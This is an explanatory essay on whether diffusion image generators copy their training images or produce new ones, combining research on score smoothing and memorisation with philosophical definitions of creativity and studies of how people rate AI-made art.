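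In the example with training points at −1 and +1, suppose +1 is captioned "cat" and −1 is captioned "dog". With the prompt "cat", only +1 affects the exact score, which is (1 − x)/t everywhere. This is a straight line, so Chen's penalty on bending leaves it unchanged, and every path leads to the training image. A very specific prompt could therefore make copying more likely. But a real network uses the same settings for all prompts, so what it learns from dogs can still affect how it draws cats.

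Many prompts match no training image. If no photograph in the training set shows a dog in a cowboy hat, the formula has nothing to average, so the exact score for that prompt doesn't exist. The network has to combine what it learned from other captions. Much of the novelty that users notice comes from such combinations, which Chen's theorems don't address.

Generators usually strengthen the effect of the prompt with a technique called guidance. In its common form, the program calculates one score with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

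guided score = score without prompt + g · (score with prompt − score without prompt)

With g = 1, this is the score with the prompt. For the noisy point at x = 0.2 and t = 1, the exact score is about 0 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, so g = 3 gives a guided score of about 2.4. In this small example, every point still ends at +1. But in general, a guided score isn't the score of the noised training set, so the argument that the reverse flow must return the training set no longer applies. Chen's results on smoothing don't cover guidance either.

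Commercial models may also go through further training with different aims. Google DeepMind lists reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback among the safety measures for Nano Banana Pro. Chen's theory concerns only the loss for removing noise, so it can't predict how such training affects novelty.

### How researchers count copies

In 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini systematically extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, showing that large text-to-image models can copy too. Zhou and colleagues used a modified version of this method on small models trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

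The researchers generated 100,000 pictures with each model and found the 50 training pictures nearest to each one, comparing them pixel by pixel. They divided the distance to the nearest training picture by the average distance to the other 49, and kept the 1 per cent of generated pictures with the lowest ratios. A low ratio means that a picture is much closer to one training picture than to the rest of the 50. A plain blue sky, which resembles many training pictures, would have a higher ratio.

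Next, they used a network trained to recognise images to compare each remaining picture with its nearest training example. They kept the pair only if the distance between the two was less than twice the distance from that training example to its own nearest neighbour in the training set. Finally, a person viewed each remaining pair side by side and checked whether the two pictures were nearly identical in fine detail.

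This procedure found 514 copies for the standard model, or about one in every 195 generated pictures. The true number could be higher, because the first step keeps only 1,000 candidates no matter how often the model copies.

Zhou and colleagues used a simpler test with their set of 1,200 cat and caracal pictures. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than two thirds of its distance to the second nearest. By this rule, 128 of the 1,000 pictures generated by the standard model were copies.

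The number of images counted as copies depends heavily on the threshold. A second model, which didn't receive the noise level as an input, produced 92 copies by the same rule. None would have counted under the stricter threshold of one third that Bonnaire and colleagues used for celebrity faces, because the lowest ratio was 0.36.

The simpler test also misses copies of pictures that appear twice in the training set. Such a copy is equally close to both, so the ratio is 1 and the test counts the copy as new. On CIFAR-10, the ratio didn't separate the models at all, so Zhou and colleagues used the longer procedure. They attribute the failure to the density of the training set, where even a new picture has many close neighbours, and call for better measures of copying at a realistic scale.

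Measures of image quality don't reveal copying. The standard CIFAR-10 model produced hundreds of copies of its training pictures, but its Fréchet Inception Distance from the training set (6.49) was almost the same as its distance from pictures it had never seen (6.56).

### Which pictures get copied

Repetition in the training set greatly increases copying. Of the 514 copies, 190 were of three pictures of cars that all occur repeatedly in CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues found that two of them occur more than 50 times.

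A generator that used the exact score would be a perfect copier, producing every entry in its training set equally often. A picture that occurs 50 times among 50,000 entries would appear about 100 times in 100,000 samples, so the two most repeated cars would appear about 200 times in total. The trained network came close to that, with 190 copies of the three cars. But a perfect copier would also produce well over 99,000 copies of the other pictures, and the search found only 324. The search could have missed some, but it would have had to miss tens of thousands to close the gap. The trained network therefore seems to have largely copied the repeated cars but produced new pictures in nearly all other cases.

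For Imagen 4, Google removed duplicate images and gave similar ones less weight to limit how closely the outputs would fit the training data. Removing duplicates can't prevent all copying, since 324 of the copies in the CIFAR-10 test were of pictures other than the three cars. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research, including *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, for the finding that copied pictures tend to be either repeated or isolated (far from all the other training pictures). An isolated picture has few neighbours close enough to pull a noisy point away from it.

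Small training sets also encourage copying, as Bonnaire and colleagues found by measuring how long copying takes to begin. The two experiments by Zhou and colleagues support this. Their training settings imply that the network trained on each cat picture about 2,100 times and each CIFAR-10 picture about 2,600 times, so repetition doesn't explain why the cat model copied more. The comparison isn't exact, because the cat pictures had four times as many pixels and the tests for copying were different.

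Zhou and colleagues also measured the angle between the network's score and the exact score near the training pictures. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the angle averaged about 6 degrees for the cats and 43 degrees for CIFAR-10. The cat network had learned almost exactly the direction back to each training picture. The CIFAR-10 network was far less precise, presumably because it hadn't memorised the pictures and so couldn't always separate faint noise from real texture.

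The CIFAR-10 result doesn't fit Chen's formula well. In the formula, smoothing changes the score between training examples but leaves it exact near each one, where almost all noisy points lie when the noise is low. A network trained on photographs can evidently depart from the exact score near the examples too, which may help explain why it copies much less than the formula does.

### Memorisation without copies

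A network can memorise its training pictures without reproducing any of them. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorisation and define it as a systematic difference in how a model treats training pictures and unseen ones. The term doesn't refer to a recurring face or background in otherwise new pictures.

They added noise to training pictures and to unseen pictures, asked a diffusion model to clean both, and calculated the relative gap between the errors:

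G = (error on unseen pictures − error on training pictures) / error on training pictures

If the error is 0.10 on training pictures and 0.12 on unseen ones, G is 0.2. Kaiser and Kollmann measured the gap in research models trained on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. It grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets, and was concentrated at intermediate noise levels. After long enough training, the models got worse at cleaning unseen pictures while still improving on the training pictures.

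The better models had the larger gaps, which suggests that copying may not disappear as generators improve. A falling error on unseen pictures does not rule out memorisation either. Kaiser and Kollmann cite a 2026 study by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which that error kept falling while the generated pictures moved closer to the training set.

Kaiser and Kollmann paused image generation at intermediate noise levels and had the model predict the finished picture. They used a network that recognises image content to compare each prediction with its 20 most similar training pictures and its 20 most similar unseen pictures of the same class. Longer training and larger models widened the gap between the predictions' similarity to the training pictures and their similarity to the unseen ones. But the predictions didn't become less similar to the unseen pictures, so the models hadn't simply lost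 general knowledge as they copied more.

Their explanation comes from a toy model with training points spaced evenly around a circle and unseen points halfway between them. They imitated an imperfect network by replacing each training point with a small cloud and calculating the exact score for the clouds. Smaller clouds, which represent a more accurate network, gave a larger gap. Stronger guidance, the technique that makes a generator follow its prompt, also widened the gap in the toy model. This suggests that guidance could also tie a generator more closely to its training pictures.

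However, these clouds are a form of kernel density estimation, which also spreads points off the manifold. So the toy model can explain why a more accurate network treats its training pictures differently, but not why the new pictures look good.

### When there is nothing real in the gap

Interpolation produces points between two examples whether or not those points are realistic. Chen's training points sit on a line that represents the data manifold, so every point between them is assumed to be realistic. Real image collections also contain separate kinds of picture with no realistic intermediates. For example, a photograph of three apples and a photograph of four have no realistic midpoint, and a generator that stopped between them might draw a half-formed fourth apple.

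Zhou and colleagues produced such hybrids by smoothing the score more than training does by itself. Their CIFAR-10 models generated what they call a "frog car", a "cat dog" and a "blue horse", none of which they expect from the standard model. They present these pictures as examples of creative fusion, but someone who had asked for a cat would probably consider the cat dog a mistake. The mathematics provides no way to tell a creative fusion from a mistake, because the same process produces both and only the viewer's purpose differs.

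Too much smoothing caused a different problem on celebrity faces. When the models blended each training picture with its 100 nearest neighbours in pixel space, the generated images drifted towards a blurred average face. The Fréchet Inception Distance between these images and the training pictures was about 37 to 63, depending on the settings, compared with less than 8 for the standard model.

Commercial systems also struggle when there is no valid image between two kinds of picture. Google writes that all current models, including Imagen 4, have difficulty producing an exact number of objects and reasoning about parts. Interpolating between separate kinds of picture could cause some of these errors, including hands with the wrong number of fingers. But excessive locality can also produce extra limbs, and Google doesn't say which of the two is responsible.

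### Smoothing the score on purpose

If smoothing prevents copying, developers could add more of it. Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

One option is to stop giving the network the noise level of its input. For a known noise level, the exact score assigns a training picture a large weight only if its distance from the input is about what that much noise would produce. Without the noise level, many distances are plausible, so more training pictures keep some influence.

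The other method, temperature smoothing, changes the weights directly. In the exact score, the weight of each training picture depends on an exponential function, and Zhou and colleagues divide the exponent by a number called the temperature. If the nearest picture has a million times the weight of the next one, a temperature of 10 reduces the ratio to the tenth root of a million, or about 4 to 1. They raise the temperature as the noise falls, because at low noise a single picture would otherwise get nearly all the weight.

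On the cats and caracals, removing the noise level reduced the copies from 128 to 92 per 1,000 pictures. Adding temperature smoothing over the 30 nearest training pictures reduced them to 11, and smoothing over 100 reduced them to 4. The CIFAR-10 results were more mixed:

| Model | All copies per 100,000 | Copies of the three cars | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 514 | 190 | 324 |
| Without the noise level | 447 | 183 | 264 |
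| Also smoothed over 10 neighbours | 530 | 292 | 238 |
| Also smoothed over 30 neighbours | 426 | 254 | 172 |

The strongest smoothing in this test nearly halved the number of copies, not counting the cars. But both smoothed models copied the cars more often than the standard model did. This makes sense for a picture that occurs more than 50 times, because its 10 or 30 nearest neighbours may all be the same car, and blending identical pictures changes nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend removing duplicates before training, whichever method a developer uses.

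The method reduces image quality somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the Fréchet Inception Distance from the training pictures rose from 6.49 to 7.33 without the noise level, and to just over 8 with temperature smoothing over 30 neighbours. The extra computing time depends on how the program finds the neighbours. On celebrity faces, searching in pixel space made each training step about 23 per cent slower, while searching with a recognition network added about 1 per cent.

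Removing the noise level also causes problems during generation. The program still follows a fixed schedule of noise levels, but the picture can become clean ahead of the schedule. A generator that follows the smooth flow may then take steps that are far too large and fail completely. Generators that add fresh noise at each step correct themselves. One remedy for the smooth flow is to measure the distance to the nearest training picture at every step, which requires keeping the training set available during generation.

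Zhou and colleagues did not test any of this with text prompts. Their largest pictures were faces of 256 by 256 pixels, and they judged those results only by eye. No one yet knows whether deliberate smoothing would reduce copying in a commercial generator without making its pictures blurry or unrelated to the prompt.

### What "it doesn't copy" can mean

May began the Creative Bloq article by saying that Google had proved its generators invent images and don't merely copy. This is true of most pictures in these experiments, but not all. Saying that a generator doesn't copy can only describe what it usually does. Even a service that copied once in 100,000 pictures would produce ten copies in every million.

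An average copying rate can also mislead. The CIFAR-10 model copied about 0.5 per cent of the time, but the risk was concentrated on a few training pictures. A user who gave a text-to-image system the caption of a picture repeated many times in its training data could be much more likely to get a copy than one who asked for a dog in a cowboy hat.

Neither the Imagen 4 model card nor the Nano Banana Pro model card gives a rate for copying training images. Google DeepMind lists as a known limitation that Nano Banana Pro infrequently copies and pastes from the picture a user has asked it to edit. That is a different fault, since the copied material comes from the user, not the training set.

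## Whether making something new is enough to be creative

Even if an image generator never copied, its images would meet only the least disputed condition for creativity, which is novelty. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what else creativity requires. Some add only that the work must be valuable, while others also require it to be surprising or to come from someone acting with a purpose.

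### New and valuable

Most psychologists use the "standard definition" of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in a 2012 article: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness" (quoted in Aru, 2024). According to Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, the article is still the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*. Other psychologists write "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate" instead of "effective", as the philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The effectiveness requirement excludes what Immanuel Kant called "original nonsense", such as a meaningless string of letters.

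Whether something is new also depends on what it is compared with. Livingston, in *Explicating ‘creativity’*, observes that every event is new in that it has never happened before, so novelty alone excludes nothing. He suggests that an event might count as novel only if it is the first of its kind. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden counts the girl as creative even though Shakespeare had the idea first.

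Chen's novelty resembles the girl's, because a picture only has to differ from those in the training set. It would be new in Chen's sense even if an identical photograph already existed elsewhere. The two networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on different photographs are close to a machine version of the *Macbeth* example. They made nearly the same new pictures without copying each other, so each picture was new to the network that made it. Another photograph of a cat doesn't obviously pass Livingston's stricter test, which requires it to be the first of some kind.

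Chen also addresses value, but only in the weak sense of plausibility. A plausible picture of a cat may still be dull, and a plausible drug molecule may not treat any disease. When someone asks for a particular picture, an effective result must also match the request, but Chen's analysis leaves out prompts.

Some philosophers would not count this against a generator, because they reject or weaken the value condition. Berys Gaut holds that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so a new torture device can be creative if it works well as one. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird go further and argue that even a torture device that fails, by killing its victims too quickly, can be creative if its inventor made it in the right way. Dropping the value condition therefore doesn't make Chen's case easier, since Hills and Bird put more weight on how a thing is made.

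### Surprise, and three ways to be creative

Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce things that are "new, surprising, and valuable", and describes three ways of doing it.

One way to be creative is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, the first elected Mayor of London, as a newt because he was known for his love of newts. The combination has to have some point, or it is like "shaking marbles in a bag".

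Another way is to explore an existing style and find something its rules already allowed. Boden compares this to leaving the motorway and discovering a village that was on the map all along. The most radical way is to transform the style by changing its rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arnold Schoenberg did this in music by dropping the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key.

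Chen's interpolation is most like Boden's exploration. The sheet of recognisable pictures is roughly the map, and a new picture is a point on it where there was no training example. But Boden's maps are styles of thinking with rules, such as the rules for writing limericks, whereas Chen's sheet is only a region where pictures are likely. The patch theory comes closer to having rules, such as the majority rule in Kamb and Ganguli's black and white example.

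Combination fits less well, because nothing in either theory ensures that a combination has a point. The "frog car" that Zhou and colleagues produced is as improbable as a mayor with a newt's tail. But the cartoonists chose a newt for a reason, while the smoothing formula blends whichever training pictures are nearby.

Neither theory describes transformation. In Chen's worked example, no sample ends up beyond the outermost training points. A trained network also doesn't change its own settings while it generates a picture. Boden mentions programs that do alter their own rules, by making random changes and keeping the best results. A diffusion model might still astonish its viewers, but score smoothing gives no particular reason to expect it.

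### Does someone have to mean it?

Many philosophers think that a new and valuable product is creative only if it came about in the right way. In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes argue that this involves agency, meaning roughly that the creator is responsible for the result and didn't produce it by accident. They suggest that someone explaining why a Jackson Pollock painting is creative would probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and not just how the painting looks. They also point out that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we don't praise those who aren't responsible for what they do. They admit that none of their arguments is conclusive by itself.

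Gaut gives the most detailed version of this view. He calls the missing ingredient "flair", and Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, sets out its four parts together with the cases that each one excludes:

| What flair requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A relevant purpose | Knocking over paint that happens to make a beautiful picture |
| Some understanding or skill | Mechanically trying every possible combination |
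| Some judgement in applying rules | Painting by numbers |
| An ability to evaluate the work | A chimpanzee whose trainer takes the painting away when it looks good |

Other philosophers deny that agency is necessary. Rudolf Arnheim and, in later work, Boden have called trees or evolution creative. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a result can be unintended without being a fluke. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the strings harmonise because of the tuning, whatever the player intended. He thinks training tunes a neural network much as experience and genes tuned the songwriter Neil Young.

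Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, accept much of this but object that a single success could be luck. They define creativity as an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. In their view, a creator's intentions are good evidence of that ability, but so are a record of repeated success and a design intended to produce such results. They would call a sealed box creative if it kept producing masterpieces.

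The guitar comparison fits poorly with Chen's explanation, in which new pictures appear only when a network misses its training target. The novelty is more like the sound of a guitar that nobody finished tuning. But the smoothing is systematic, and Chen stresses that it "isn't a random fluke", so the novelty isn't an accident like the spilled paint. A generator that reliably produced good new pictures would satisfy Pearson and colleagues even if it had been trained to copy.

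### Three pictures under each definition

The definitions differ on whether a point between two training points, a patch mosaic, or a picture that a person picked from many outputs is creative.

| Account | Point between two training points | Patch mosaic | Picture a person picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard definition | New, but valuable only if something worthwhile lies in the gap | New as a whole, and valuable if the parts fit together | New unless it is a copy, and valuable at least to that person |
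| Boden | Weak exploration | Exploration or combination, possibly without a point | The same, but someone has seen a point in it |
| Gaut | Not creative | Not creative | Possibly creative, with the credit going to the person |
| Pearson and colleagues | Creative if the generator reliably makes valuable things this way | Creative on the same condition | Creative on the same condition, even without the person |

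A picture that someone has picked is the hardest case, because selection is part of creative work. The chemist Linus Pauling said that to have good ideas, you need to have many and learn which to throw away. Boden describes artworks in which a program makes random changes to images and a person picks the most pleasing ones for the next round. She writes that making the changes is relatively easy, but it is hard to state our aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to do the picking.

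Gaut's chimpanzee example suggests that the person who evaluates the picture deserves the credit for that part of the work. Gaut also accepts that a creator can exploit luck, and calls serendipity "the skilful use of chance". Someone who looks through a hundred generated pictures and recognises why one is right could therefore be creative in his sense, even if the generator isn't.

The contribution may be small, however. Choosing one picture out of a hundred conveys less information than seven yes-or-no answers, so almost every detail of the picture comes from somewhere else. A photographer who chooses one frame from a hundred makes an equally small choice, but has usually also decided where to point the camera.

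### Geometry and self-expression

May writes in Creative Bloq that a painter draws on "lived experience, taste, doubt and choice", while a model that finds a midpoint between two images is doing "geometry, not self-expression".

A mathematical description doesn't by itself show that a process is uncreative. Langland-Hassan notes that most scientific accounts of the brain also describe it as following laws, and people don't usually conclude that human creativity is an illusion. Boden made a similar point in 1990, writing that a science of creativity can accept that creativity "is a marvel, despite denying that it is a mystery" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2026).

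This reply refutes the contrast with geometry but not the rest of May's argument. Even if equations described Van Gogh's experiences and tastes, he would still have had them to express. Self-expression is therefore compatible with equations, but that doesn't mean a diffusion model has anything to express.

Langland-Hassan, who is generally optimistic about AI creativity, concedes that image generators may lack an individual perspective. He suggests that general image generators have no distinctive voice because they learn from almost everything on the internet, and that models trained on small, carefully chosen collections might seem more individual. But a narrow training set doesn't seem to be enough. The generator that Scarvelis and colleagues built from butterfly photographs doesn't express a view of butterflies. If an artist chose the collection, any perspective in the results might well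 be the artist's.

A better reply is that creativity doesn't always involve self-expression. Boden's examples include steam engines, vacuum cleaners and cooking recipes, and Chen's include drug molecules. May's argument is therefore stronger as an argument about art. But Vlaad (2026) argues that some AI-generated images are artworks, and that it makes more sense to call the popular ones bad art than to deny that they are art.

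### Problems that mattered to Van Gogh and Monet

May next argues that the novelty in Van Gogh's and Monet's work came with "a lived problem the artist was trying to solve". He traces Van Gogh's swirling skies to Japanese woodblock prints, the painter's struggles with mental illness and years of technical experiment. Monet, he writes, painted Rouen Cathedral 30 times because he wanted to know how changing light altered a single subject.

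Artists recombine what they have seen too. Langland-Hassan mentions Bob Dylan's debt to Woody Guthrie and Amy Winehouse's to Billie Holiday, and May's own account of Van Gogh includes the woodblock prints. These examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks that recombination can't be creative. But May objects that the model has no reason for its recombinations, and Boden's requirement that a combination have a point gives him some support.

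Langland-Hassan also argues that a neural network can't be making a collage, because it stores no files of its training material to cut up. But a model without stored files can still copy, as the CIFAR-10 model did with the repeated cars.

A stronger reply is that artists often work without knowing what they are trying to do. Langland-Hassan quotes the songwriter Paul Simon, who deliberately avoids thinking about what a song should say, and Neil Young, who stops writing as soon as he catches himself thinking. Their accounts show that a creator needn't plan the result. Gaut would agree, since he holds that nobody can create by following an exact plan.

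But the songwriters still use purpose and judgement. Both have sat down to write a song, and Young decides when to stop and start again, which is a kind of evaluation. The generator in Chen's theory has no comparable step. It follows the score until the noise is gone, whether the result is a copy, a convincing new cat or a half-formed hybrid. The planning step in Nano Banana Pro may come closer to evaluation, but Chen's mathematics doesn't cover it.

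Helliwell thinks that AI could have flair if skill can take the place of understanding. She argues that only some algorithms can make good images, and that they learn this ability and can practise it. It is doubtful, though, that a diffusion model can practise. Generating more pictures doesn't change the network, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that further training on the same examples eventually makes it copy them. A developer can stop the training in time, so the network may still have a skill, but it depends on the developer to judge when the practice should end.

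### A stake in the outcome

May also writes that a diffusion model has "nothing resembling a stake in the outcome". The philosopher John Haugeland similarly complained that computers in general don't "give a damn". Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, who build creative software, acknowledge a version of the problem. Their 2017 paper, *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, says that such systems generally can't explain why they are being creative without referring to their designers' values and goals. This seems right for the generators that Chen studied, which remove noise because their developers trained them to.

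A stake needn't be as personal as May's examples suggest. The engineer Paul MacCready said he worked on his prize-winning human-powered aircraft because he needed money to pay off debts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the case as evidence that people can be creative for external rewards, which counts against the idea that the problem has to matter for its own sake. But MacCready still cared whether the aircraft flew.

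Anyone who rejects May's argument completely has to hold that creativity requires no stake at all. Pearson and colleagues defend this view by noting that people call evolution creative even though evolution has no desires. Paul and Stokes would probably consider that a loose use of the word, since they think "This sunset is creative" is nonsense. Both sides appeal to how people use the word, so neither can refute the other by learning more about diffusion models.

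### What the person writing the prompt contributes

The user may have a purpose even if the model lacks one. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul expect that people who learn a program made a picture will hesitate to call the program creative, but may still credit its programmers and perhaps the users who wrote the prompts.

Pearson and colleagues object that neither group can accurately predict what the system will produce. They add that most prompting takes little effort, and that some services use a language model to rewrite the prompt. But the objection about prediction would apply to human artists too. Pollock could hardly have known where every drop of paint would land. How much control and judgement a person exercises seems more important, and that varies widely.

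Malecki et al. (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, note that a prompt can specify the content, form and style of a picture, and that people without artistic training learn prompting fairly easily. How much the user contributes varies. Langland-Hassan contributed little more than the topic when he asked GPT-4 to write an interesting prompt about creativity, imagination and AI, then gave it to the image generator Midjourney. Someone else might revise a prompt for days and reject hundreds of pictures because none captures a particular memory. That person has a purpose, evaluates the results and cares about the outcome, so the user could meet all of May's requirements.

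This reply can answer May's criticism of the picture, but it doesn't show that the model is creative. If the user supplies the purpose, the creative agent is the user, or perhaps the user and the program together. Chen wrote about "the creativity of diffusion models", and the mathematics behind that phrase includes neither a prompt nor a person choosing among the results.

### Are the critics raising the bar?

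Defenders of AI creativity often suspect that their opponents change the test whenever a machine passes it. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recounts a conversation from less than a week after news that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A fellow researcher told him that AI still wasn't creative because it had never posed a question of that importance. Häggström replies that a mathematical question takes years to acquire such prestige, and AI has been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. He also thinks his colleague was confusing creativity with personal taste.

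Langland-Hassan makes a similar argument from the Torrance tests, a widely used set of creativity tests. In a study by Guzik and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 took the verbal tests eight times, and its best results matched or beat the best of 24 students on fluency, flexibility and originality. He argues that anyone who denies that GPT-4 is creative has to say either that the tests don't measure creativity or that they do so only in humans. The second option is easier to defend than he suggests, because the tests score answers, and examiners can take agency for granted if everyone who takes the tests is human.

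The accusation is only partly true of May. Van Gogh and Monet are a very high standard, and Boden would also count as creative the street artists who draw new portraits every day in London's Leicester Square. But the street artists have purposes too, so May could make the same argument using them instead. The requirement of agency also predates image generators. Gaut set out his conditions years before they appeared, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace denied that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could "originate anything".

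### A dispute about facts or about a word?

Chen and May largely agree about the facts. May accepts the mathematics, and Chen doesn't claim that a diffusion model has experiences, problems or a stake in anything. If Chen had written "novelty" instead of "creativity", every theorem would still hold and May's main objection would disappear.

Chen's wording occasionally suggests more than the theorems prove. The blog post describes a model that "explores the space" around two cat pictures "to suggest a third", as though it were looking for something, whereas in the mathematics a point moves more slowly and stops in the gap between them.

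Disputes of this kind are common in the study of creativity. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* argues that researchers who interpret the word differently don't necessarily disagree about reality, and may only have yet to settle on a technical language. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, says that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer.

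Pearson and colleagues think ordinary usage should carry some weight. They searched Google Books and a large collection of online news for "creative AI" and compared it with phrases such as "creative painter" and "creative musician". Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in books from about 2017 and also rose recently in the news. They don't treat this as proof, because the phrase also appears in texts that deny AI is creative. It can also mean AI for creative work, much as "creative software" means software for designers. Their data end in 2022, before most people had used an image generator, so the counts are weak evidence of what people think now.

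The word still matters because calling something creative usually praises it. Colton, Cook and colleagues describe creativity as an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people keep disputing its proper use even when they understand each other. Boden traces many of these arguments to disagreements about value. For May, much of a picture's value lies in why someone made it, whereas Chen defines creativity by the result alone.

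One factual disagreement in this debate is over how similar human and machine creation are. The newsletter writer guillermopower and the researcher Benjamin Hoover emphasise the similarities. Aru, who reviewed the neurobiology of creativity, concluded that the products can be similar but the internal processes are different. Further research could show how large the difference is, but people would still have to decide whether a machine must work as we do to be called creative.

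## How people judge machine-made images

Whether a picture is valuable or surprising depends partly on the viewer, so no theorem about diffusion models can settle the question. Psychologists study it by asking people to rate pictures. In some studies, they hide who made the pictures. In others, they show AI-made pictures and change only the label naming the maker.

### Drawings rated without their source

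Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, compared people with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a diffusion model from 2023. They showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who imagined pictures based on each shape and drew one of them. They then gave the same shapes to SDXL, which they had trained further on the human drawings so that its own would look similar. Its prompt included a participant's idea in one condition and only a basic instruction to make a drawing in the other.

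The 255 raters didn't know where the drawings came from. Each rated 120 of them for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity. On a creativity score that combined all five, the artists scored 0.35 higher than the non-artists, 0.43 higher than SDXL with human ideas, and 0.83 higher than SDXL without human ideas. The non-artists and SDXL with human ideas did not differ significantly overall, although the non-artists scored higher on originality.

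Prompting SDXL with a borrowed idea closed about half of the gap between its score and the artists', without changing how the model removes noise. Chen's theory doesn't cover prompts, so it can't account for the biggest difference in SDXL's score.

Rondini and colleagues conclude that current models aren't capable of independent creative behaviour. That is too broad a claim to rest on one older model with a vague prompt. They couldn't test newer commercial models in the same way, because outsiders can't retrain them to imitate the drawings. A system that plans a picture before rendering it, as Nano Banana Pro reportedly does, might supply some of the idea that a vague prompt leaves out.

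The ratings also don't separate novelty from value well. A single factor accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation across the five scales, so a rater who liked a drawing usually called it original too. The raters couldn't check a drawing against SDXL's training set either, so they might have given a copy a high originality score.

The AI model GPT-4o was a poor substitute for human raters. Its originality scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with theirs. When the researchers showed it examples of human ratings, its correlations on the five scales rose to between 0.57 and 0.68.

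### When people have picked out the AI images

*Beauty Is Human* (Zihan Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public online test from 2024 in which AI pictures did much better. A blogger mixed 24 well-regarded human artworks with 26 AI-made pictures, and 11,123 people guessed which were which. The median score was 60 per cent correct. Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had guessed its source, 55.6 per cent chose an AI-made picture.

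People who make AI art supplied the AI pictures, and the blogger removed the ones with obvious defects, so the test is closer to comparing artists with people using models than with models alone. The participants were mostly readers of one blog, and their favourite picture isn't necessarily the one they would call most creative.

People tended to believe that a human had made the picture they liked best. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The difference was similar for AI-made and human-made favourites. Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, and 80 per cent of those thought a person had made it.

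People may take being moved by a picture as evidence that a human made it, or they may enjoy a picture more because they already think a human made it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants named their favourite after guessing the sources.

Other experiments have found conflicting preferences. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024) found that its 201 participants couldn't reliably identify AI images but liked them more than the human ones. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues) suggests that such contradictions may depend on whether the experiment asks viewers to compare the two kinds of art. The choice of pictures probably matters at least as much.

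### What a "made by AI" label changes

In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of beliefs about who made a painting. They generated paintings with Gemini 3 Pro Image, the model behind Nano Banana Pro, and kept 94 that people couldn't reliably identify as AI-made. The main experiments used only these paintings, but the researchers labelled some as human work and swapped the labels between participants. Participants rated how much they liked each painting from 1 to 7.

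The first experiment had 65 participants, who saw the paintings in pairs. The second had 126. Some saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and the others looked for at least five seconds and thought about its meaning. The third had 127 participants, some of whom also read a description of about 30 words.

| Condition | "Human" label | "AI" label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
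| Pairs of paintings | 5.29 | 4.87 | 0.42 |
| Half-second glimpse | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.11 |
| Time to reflect | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.45 |
| No description | 5.17 | 4.77 | 0.40 |
| With description | 5.41 | 5.29 | 0.12 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people who reflect on a painting look for an intention behind it, and that an AI label makes them doubt there is one. The researchers may have added to the effect by asking the reflective group to consider the "intended creative meaning" while asking the other group for a first impression of visual appeal.

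GPT-4 drafted the descriptions, which didn't mention any maker. They still raised liking for the paintings labeled as AI-made by about 0.5 points. Viewers may therefore be able to enjoy a picture without believing that it has a human purpose, if something helps them find meaning in it.

These experiments measured liking, but labels also affect judgments of creativity. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found in four experiments with 1,708 people that they considered the same artwork less creative when its label said AI had made it. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments. The label's effect was moderate for judgments of meaning, which include creativity and skill, and small for emotional responses and basic perception, such as how colourful a picture looks.

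Dolan (2026) reported in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that the effect was stronger among older people and in online experiments. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an autonomous artist, which doesn't reflect how artists use it.

Researchers usually call the label effect a bias. That is clearly right for ratings of colour, since a picture has the same colours whoever made it. Whether it is right for ratings of creativity depends on the definition. If creativity requires purpose and judgment, as Gaut holds, then learning that a model made the picture is a good reason to lower the rating, but it is not a good reason under the standard definition.

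### New pictures that resemble each other

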